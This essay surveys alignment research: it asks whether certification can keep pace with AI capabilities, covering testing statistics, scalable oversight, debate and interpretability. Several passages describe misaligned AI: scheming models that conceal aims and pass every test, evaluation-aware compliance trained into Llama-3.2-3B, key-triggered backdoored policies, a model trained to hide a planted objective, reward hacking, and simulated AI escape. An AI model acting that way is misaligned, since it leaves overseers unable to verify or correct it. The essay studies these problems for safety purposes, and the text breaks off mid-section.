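# How fast AI alignment research is expected to progress before transformative AI arrives

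## What certifying a powerful AI model in time would require

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems aligned and how to find out whether they are. Much of the field's urgency comes from the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. Several companies are trying to build such systems, and it is unclear whether alignment research will mature before they succeed.

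The word "intend" in the definition needs care. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards, so people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" and blame it on misalignment. But an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can go a long time without causing any. Anyone testing for alignment therefore has to define the intended behavior before looking at the results.

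Making a model aligned is also a different task from knowing that it is aligned. An aligned model may look the same from the outside as a scheming one, which hides misaligned aims from its overseers in order to pursue them later. A scheming model could pass every test, and a developer who had trained an aligned model could have no way to show it.

Certifying a model means having strong enough evidence, before anyone relies on the model, to rule out dangerous misalignment to a stated standard. The usual format is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can rest on alignment or on control, which means measures meant to prevent a catastrophe even if the system is misaligned and works against them.

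### The timing condition

Write C for a level of capability. Let K(C) be the date at which developers can first certify models of that level, and R(C) the date at which somebody first relies on one. Alignment research is in time for level C if

K(C) ≤ R(C).

Reliance can begin well before public release, since a company that uses a new model for its own research is already relying on it. R(C) depends on whoever relies on such a model first, so one careful developer who waits does not postpone it if a competitor goes ahead. The condition also has to be met separately at each capability level, because methods that suffice for this year's models may fail on stronger ones, whose work is harder to check. Faster alignment research moves K(C) earlier and slower capability growth moves R(C) later, so either can help meet the condition. If the condition still isn't met, developers have to depend on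 control from R(C) until K(C).

Großmann would object to this whole approach. On that view, safety is a continuing process that no single certificate can settle, because deployment changes the environment a model acts in and because individually aligned agents can still behave badly as a group. This seems right about permanent, all-purpose certificates, but most of the objection doesn't apply to a certificate that covers a stated use, a stated number of interacting copies and a limited period. Such a certificate would still have to exist before people start relying on the model.

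Evidence for a certificate could come from three lines of research. One is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. Interpretability could add evidence about situations that no test covered. For example, researchers who had found the computation behind a model's good behaviour could examine whether that behaviour depends on the model expecting to be watched.

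Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge reliably alone. A developer could plant errors in such work, measure how often the method catches them, and cite that rate as grounds for trusting the grades a model received in training and tests.

Alignment training shapes a model's behaviour and character through rewards or chosen data. It gives a certifier a reason to expect good behaviour, along with measurements of bad behaviour before and after training. That reason is incomplete because the model must generalise from finite examples, preferences or principles to situations absent from its training.

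### Why passing tests is not enough

The obvious check is to test the model many times and count the failures. If the trials are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the tester can therefore bound the failure rate at about 0.1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

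A 0.1% failure rate is good enough for many products, but at a million uses a day it permits a thousand failures a day. If the failure is sabotage of a safety experiment, even a handful may be too many. Großmann adds that an autonomous system able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many others. Trials also take more work as models improve. If each trial is a task that takes a person a week, three million trials amount to roughly 60,000 years of human work, all of which needs grading.

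The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, breaks that assumption. A model might recognise a share r of all tests and never misbehave in those, but misbehave at rate q when it believes the situation is real. The tester would then see failures at the rate (1 − r)q, so 3,000 clean trials would show only that q is below about 0.1% divided by (1 − r), and the tester does not know r. That bound is about 1% if the model recognises 90% of tests and 10% if it recognises 99%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean trials can put a bound on q.

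Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem in general form. A test protocol E can reach only a finite set of interaction histories. Each hypothesis θ about what the model is like implies a policy, which gives a probability for every action based on the history so far and any side information z available to the model. Running E on a model of type θ produces a probability distribution over test results, and the tester can verify θ only if no rival hypothesis produces the same distribution. If z carries some information about whether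 E is running, a model that is aligned everywhere and a model that complies only when z points to a test can produce the same distribution of results, and no statistical analysis of those results will separate them. A clean record therefore shows that the model has one of the policies that comply under test conditions, but not which one. The results also can't distinguish a model that deliberately complies during tests from a brittle one that has overfitted to their style.

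The theorem depends on assumptions about how flexible policies are and how much the tester can observe, so Santos-Grueiro also built an example. Fine-tuning turned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, into one that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary supervised training is therefore enough to produce such a model on purpose, but the example doesn't show whether developers produce them by accident. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful, because they find real failures and bound behaviour within the conditions tested. To establish more than that, the tester needs information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, which is the main reason to want interpretability in a safety case.

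### Formal limits on verification

If alignment could be proved directly from a model's code and weights, testing would be unnecessary. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) formally defines the most ambitious version of this idea, a universal alignment verifier. The definition starts with an alignment property, which is a set P of functions that count as safe behaviour. P must include at least one function and exclude at least one. A universal alignment verifier is an algorithm that takes any program and correctly decides whether the function it computes belongs to P. A program with a violation on even one input falls outside P.

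No such verifier can exist, for a reason long familiar in computer science under the name of Rice's theorem. Take any program M, and build a new program that first runs M to the end and then does something unsafe. If M never finishes, the new program never does anything, and suppose that this counts as safe. If M does finish, the new program is unsafe. A verifier that classified the new program correctly would thereby reveal whether M ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every M. (If doing nothing counts as unsafe, the same argument runs with a safe act in place of the unsafe one.)

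Actual neural networks are finite, so a fixed network can in principle be verified over a finite range of inputs, but the computation may be impractically long. Großmann collects the relevant results. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case. Agarwal showed in 2026 that deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses cryptography to construct a policy that misbehaves only on inputs picked out by a secret key. An efficient training method that can only query the policy cannot learn the key, so training does not remove the misbehavior, and a verifier must find it to answer correctly. The same paper includes a theorem that for any countable list of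 alignment techniques, there is some policy that none of them aligns.

This should worry a developer less than the word "impossibility" suggests. There is a bad policy for every list of techniques, but those techniques could still work on every policy that anyone will actually train. Developers don't have to certify arbitrary programs, because they choose what to build and can choose something easier to check. A real certifier can also return "not shown", whereas a universal verifier must return yes or no in every case. Rice's theorem therefore leaves room for a procedure that approves only safe systems, though it fails to approve many others that are also safe.

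Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems or properties may be easy to verify. One such proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI (2024), would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. Großmann replies that the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough, which is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. That seems a fair summary of the formal work, which excludes a general procedure that could certify any model for open-ended use. Such a procedure was the only tool that would have kept K(C) level with capabilities automatically. It remains possible in principle to certify a particular model to a stated standard for a particular use, but each certification needs its own evidence.

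### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are growing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test it.

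METR released an updated suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives a horizon of about one human work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is close to the 4 and 4.5 months that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated in April.

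At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks that AI models can handle grows about eightfold in a year. If certification methods trail the newest models by a year, developers will be relying on models that handle tasks eight times as long as any model they can certify can handle, or 64 times as long if the lag is two years. There is no comparable measure of alignment research output, only of effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that working weeks spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, enough time for task length to double twice.

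The horizon overstates the models' abilities, though, because it comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on the tasks in the updated METR suite that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal figures also suggest a shorter horizon, but they show fast improvement. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, which suggests a 50% horizon of a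 few hours rather than a week. In March they had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

METR also studied whether AI is speeding up its own development. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

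The estimate led one group of forecasters to revise their timeline substantially. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave that much AI-driven acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. Such a large revision is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be cautious about the new date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

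Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Naam says data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts including the AI Futures Project's. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, give no date. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A certification method that was ready in 2030 would be about three years late if the AI Futures Project is right, but might still be in time if progress stalls first.

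## Scalable oversight: the four-year plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July, to be used over the four years. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

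In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and safety researchers that it was solved. The four-year deadline therefore applied to convincing those researchers as well as to aligning superintelligent models.

OpenAI wanted new alignment methods because the existing ones depend on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to use AI to help people judge harder work, and to study how models trained on work people can judge behave on work they can't. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them. The goal was to build an automated researcher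 that could do the rest of the alignment research.

The announcement gives no calculation behind the four-year figure. OpenAI considered the work urgent because it believed superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. It was optimistic because early experiments had shown promise, ways to measure progress had improved, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

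Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to the announcement, had described the field much more gloomily earlier in 2023. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The second number is a loose guess that includes many people who never work on frontier models. Inside OpenAI, he counted about seven people working on scalable alignment out of some 400 staff, or 1 in 57. He still thought the problem was solvable, and he saw the lack of progress as almost no evidence of difficulty because so few people had tried. But he thought improvising with each new generation of models would probably produce ambiguous evidence, leaving nobody sure whether the newest model was safe.

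OpenAI's Superalignment team had grown to about 25 people by May 2024, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. That month, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its members, less than eleven months into the four-year plan. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to the promised computing power, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said nobody had ever settled whether the promise meant 20% in each year or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had at times struggled for computing power.

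The plan was never fairly tested, so its collapse is evidence more about OpenAI's priorities than about how hard the problem is. The experiments that the team and others later published are better evidence of the difficulty.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The team's first paper appeared in December 2023. Nobody could observe people supervising a superhuman model, because no such model existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore studied an analogy in which a small model plays the part of the human supervisor and a large one plays the superhuman model. For each task they took four steps:

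1. They trained a small model on correct answers. Its accuracy on test questions is the weak score.
2. They had this weak supervisor label a fresh set of examples, some of them wrongly.
3. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gives the strong ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

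PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right and the large model would get 90% if trained on the correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after training on the weak labels, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the large model copied its supervisor, errors included, and 1 if it reached 90%.

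There was some reason to hope for more than 0, because a large model may have already learned the relevant concept during its general training. The labels would then only have to indicate which concept to use. Burns and colleagues tested this with models related to GPT-4 whose training compute varied by a factor of ten million.

The method did best on 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training recovered about 25% of the gap at the median. That rose to nearly 80% when the training objective was changed to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. In the formula given by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the training target mixes the weak label with the student's own answer rounded to yes or no. If the weak label gives "yes"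 a probability of 30% and the student leans towards "yes", an equal mixture gives 65%, so training favours the student's answer.

On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, exceeded 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student, and fell as the student grew. Passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models helped. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that even the confidence method did not work there. This weakest result is also the most worrying of the three, because preference prediction supplies the reward in RLHF and is the task closest to real alignment training.

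Even a high PGR can leave a lot of errors. In the example above, a PGR of 0.8 corresponds to 84% accuracy, so the model still gets 16 questions in 100 wrong. Computing PGR also requires correct answers, but the method is meant for questions that nobody can answer reliably. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

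EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The larger model outperformed the smaller one on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to increase the effect failed, and the confidence method helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, too few to rule out chance. EleutherAI concluded that even when a model generalises well, somebody has to verify it against a source more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

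Burns and colleagues list two ways the real problem may be harder than their experiments. A future model will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than small models' errors are for today's large models. Today's models have also been trained on plenty of human-level work on these tasks, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on. A certificate would face a third difficulty, because a scheming model could get an excellent PGR by answering every test question correctly.

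### Debate between AI systems

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgment, which weak-to-strong training takes as it is. In this method, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge may recognise the flaw in a false answer once the other side points it out, even if the judge couldn't have found it alone. If so, developers could train models on the judge's verdicts, and honest argument would be the better strategy. One known difficulty is that a dishonest debater might make an argument so convoluted that the judge can't follow the objection to it.

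Early experiments on debate had promising results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The results were weaker when the judge could see everything, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful passages. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of debate with nothing hidden, on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference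 in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to take the critic's word instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on the method. They also found that later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so nearly all the gain came from a single critique.

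People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no gain. When AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The human result is encouraging as a correction of mistaken beliefs, but guessing would score 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, still far below what a safety case would need.

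There is less evidence for debate as a training method. Carro and colleagues credit a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence that it reduces reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend. That study came eight years after Irving proposed debate, and OpenAI had allowed four years for the whole problem. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

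### What happens as the capability gap widens

All these experiments use a particular gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how success changes as that gap grows. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model an Elo rating, the system chess uses, both as overseer (G) and as opponent (H). The overseer's chance of winning is

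p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins one time in eleven. But a lead in general ability may not produce an equal lead in every game, so Engels and colleagues measured how skill at each of four games rose with a general rating based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers.

They then estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

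| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's estimated success rate is far higher than the rest but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

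These percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the games are simple, the models were instructed to play the adversary, and the estimates extend fitted lines. Encouragingly, in three of the four games, skill at overseeing rose faster with general ability than skill at evading oversight did. That favours having models oversee slightly stronger ones in a series of small steps over taking one large step. But each model has to be trustworthy before it can oversee the next, so a delay in certifying one level of capability delays every level above it.

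### Where scalable oversight stands in late 2026

Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his researchers had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite making them the focus of their scalable oversight work for much of 2025. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging a research direction, have results that can't be checked quickly and reliably. His best guess at the reason was that extra reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they had trustworthy answers, so methods that improve reasoning could not improve the results. If he is right, the lack of progress may be due as much to the available test tasks as to the methods, but researchers would still have no good way to find out whether the methods work.

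Leike was otherwise more optimistic than he had ever been, largely because measured misalignment in current models had fallen. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, also sounded fairly positive in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He said baseline oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. But he too thought that much would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability.

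There is little sign of the formal methods in everyday use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, wrote in October that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. They give the point one sentence and offer no survey, and companies may not publish everything they do. If scalable oversight broadly means AI helping people with difficult judgments, Anthropic already practises it, since Claude does most of the reading when Leike's team reviews transcripts of model behaviour. But nobody has documented the routine use of something like debate, with a measured error rate.

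Bodkin and colleagues also describe a problem that the 2023 plan did not emphasise. AI may produce more than humans can review well before any single piece is too difficult for them to review. They quote an OpenAI researcher who said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. This is a form of AI oversight, but the two copies are equally capable and probably share many blind spots.

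*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method with a formal guarantee. The method combines penalties from weaker overseers and keeps adjusting how cautious the stronger agent must be, so that the agent's long-run rate of violations stays near a chosen level. With the level set at 10%, the measured rates were 9.7% on software tasks and 10.9% in text-based games. The guarantee holds only if someone can tell after each step whether a violation occurred, and the paper describes the method as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which are the cases that matter most in certifying a powerful model.

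On this evidence, a developer could certify a critic and a judge as graders of code by reporting how many wrong solutions they accept. It would have to repeat the measurement for the next model, since two of Elasky's five pairings showed no benefit. There is no comparable figure for fuzzy tasks, which make up much of alignment research.

With less than a year left before mid-2027, the team no longer exists, and Leike says that aligning superintelligence remains an unsolved problem. He still pursues only the smaller part of the plan, which is to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do and that they have good reason to trust. He also still names PGR as one way to measure progress in this kind of research. PGR is useful for showing that a method is improving on questions with known answers, but in 2023 the team promised evidence about models whose answers people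 could no longer check.

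## Interpretability: Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

If nobody can check a model's answers, its internal workings might still provide evidence about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed this hope in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct what they found through training and scan it again. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

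Anthropic's goal, according to the essay, was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. The two forecasts are compatible if the first is about a cruder tool or weaker models. But the second implies that the more sophisticated tool would arrive between 2030 and 2035, and Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the tool could therefore come three to nine years after the models for which it is most needed. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. His proposed remedies included more researchers and export controls on chips. He thought the controls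 could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, and researchers call such a direction a feature. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, the activations x are roughly

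x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Reading a model would be fairly easy if every feature had a neuron, a single unit of the network, to itself. Anthropic's researchers found some neurons like that, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The explanation is superposition: a model can hold more concepts than it has neurons if it gives them directions that overlap slightly. Suppose every direction has length one and a researcher tries to read feature 1 by projecting x onto d₁. The result is

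x · d₁ ≈ a₁ + a₂(d₂ · d₁) + … + aₙ(dₙ · d₁).

The terms after a₁ are interference from other features. This interference stays small as long as few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular, so features can share the same space with little loss to the model. Identifying the features is harder for researchers, because nobody knows their directions in advance.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find them. It rewrites x as a list f of feature strengths, which is much longer than x but mostly zeros, and then uses f to build an approximation x̂ of the original activations. In the basic version, training minimises

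‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

where no strength can be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer active features, which are usually easier to understand, but makes the reconstruction worse. Whatever remains in x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, and the features give no account of it. If part of what makes a model deceptive is in that remainder, a search through the features will miss it.

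Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had an AI system describe them. One feature represented literal or figurative hedging or hesitation. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature affected the model's behaviour and didn't just correlate with it. But Amodei believed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

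Circuits are groups of features that work together, and tracing them shows the steps of a model's computation. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. As of April 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one that detects lying, for example, a researcher collects activations x from cases where a model is lying and cases where it is honest, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for the lies and negative for the rest. Probes need so little compute that they can run while a model is in use. But they only measure what somebody thought to look for, and training one to detect scheming requires labelled examples of scheming.

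### Why DeepMind's team gave up on sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a fireside chat, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, he recalled that most people in the field had been excited about sparse autoencoders for more than a year because they seemed a promising way to decipher what models are thinking. His team then published negative results for them on practical tasks. Nanda answered "Basically" when his interviewer, Joshua Clymer, asked whether the team had given up on sparse autoencoders.

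He was more positive about probes. "They are a really simple, really boring technique that actually work," he told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. A simple method can do well when the target is known, because a probe only has to find one concept and needn't sort out all the others. But the 2027 goal covers most model problems, including ones nobody has listed. Sparse autoencoders were attractive because they could find concepts that researchers hadn't looked for.

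According to Robert Wiblin, who introduced the 80,000 Hours interview, the field had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. The disappointment therefore did not come from lack of interest.

### Blind audits of models with a planted objective

Anthropic tested its tools in a blind experiment. A red team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, and several blue teams had to find it without being told what it was. Marks and colleagues trained the model to believe that the reward models used in RLHF, which score a model's answers during training, had a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases while concealing this objective from users. The experiment compared access to the model's internals with access to only its inputs and outputs.

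Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Since the red team knew the right answer, this was a fairer test than asking researchers whether a set of features looks plausible. But it doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because the teams that used them might have succeeded without them.

The experiment may even have made talking to the model look more useful than it is. Developers train commercial models extensively to sound friendly and trustworthy, and experimental models get much less of this training. Simple questioning tricks that expose an experimental model could therefore fail on a commercial one, which would make internal evidence relatively more useful.

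One planted objective also can't establish a detection rate. If a method finds a share p of all problems, its chance of finding all n independently planted problems is pⁿ. At the 95% standard used for clean test records above, finding two out of two rules out only values of p below about 22%. Showing that a method finds more than half of all problems would take five out of five, and showing at least 90% would take 29 out of 29. These figures assume that planted problems are typical of the ones that arise by accident, and nobody knows whether they are.

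### Nanda's case against high reliability

In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay, Nanda argued that interpretability would not make safeguards on superintelligent AI highly reliable. He was criticising a view he had once held, that overseers need to read a model's thoughts because a scheming model could pass every behavioural test but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda accepted that behaviour is poor evidence, but he objected that people held behavioural tests to a strict standard without asking whether interpretability could meet it.

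He doubted that it could, partly because of errors in the tools. Superposition can spread an important feature over many neurons, sparse autoencoders leave things out, and researchers can misread the features they find. Researchers also have no ground truth, meaning no independent record of what a model is computing. They have to judge progress by proxies of varying quality, so it is hard to know when an explanation is right.

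For anyone writing a safety case, Nanda's most serious objection is that failing to find a mechanism for deception might only mean that the researchers missed it, although finding one would be good evidence that the model is deceptive. He asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy special cases and partly learned patterns. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he couldn't be sure. A capable model might also learn to organise its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with the available tools.

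One reply was that developers could avoid the question by running only the part of the model they understand. If they had explained 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception hidden there. An AI control researcher objected that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda added that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information missing from its feature labels, for example in the exact strengths of the features. The proposal is sound in principle, but it requires a much stricter understanding than researchers have reached.

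Nanda himself gives the better reply, that a tool can lower risk without certifying anything. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerously misaligned models and an internal check misses half. If the misses are independent, only 5% of these models get past both checks. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, 10% still get past both. So an unreliable check can be well worth having, provided it catches models that the other checks miss. Nanda suggested using probes that need little compute as a first layer, which could trigger more compute-intensive checks, such as having another AI read the model's written reasoning.

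This shows that interpretability has some use, which Nanda never denied, but it doesn't justify the MRI comparison. He tentatively defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To reduce a 10% miss rate to 0.1%, the additional layers would together have to catch 99 out of every 100 models that the tests missed. The developer would also have to measure that catch rate, which requires real cases of misalignment whose true nature is known. For now, most of the cases researchers have are ones that were planted deliberately.

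Nanda was not very confident in the forecast. He thought a major change in methods, or large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research, could prove it wrong. He also expected early transformative systems to be easier to evaluate than superintelligent ones, and thought that helping with those early systems was enough to justify investing in interpretability.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

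The most substantial new tool since then came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words. Let h be the activations at some layer and h_final the activations at the last layer, which the model converts into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in h alters h_final, both at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

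J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

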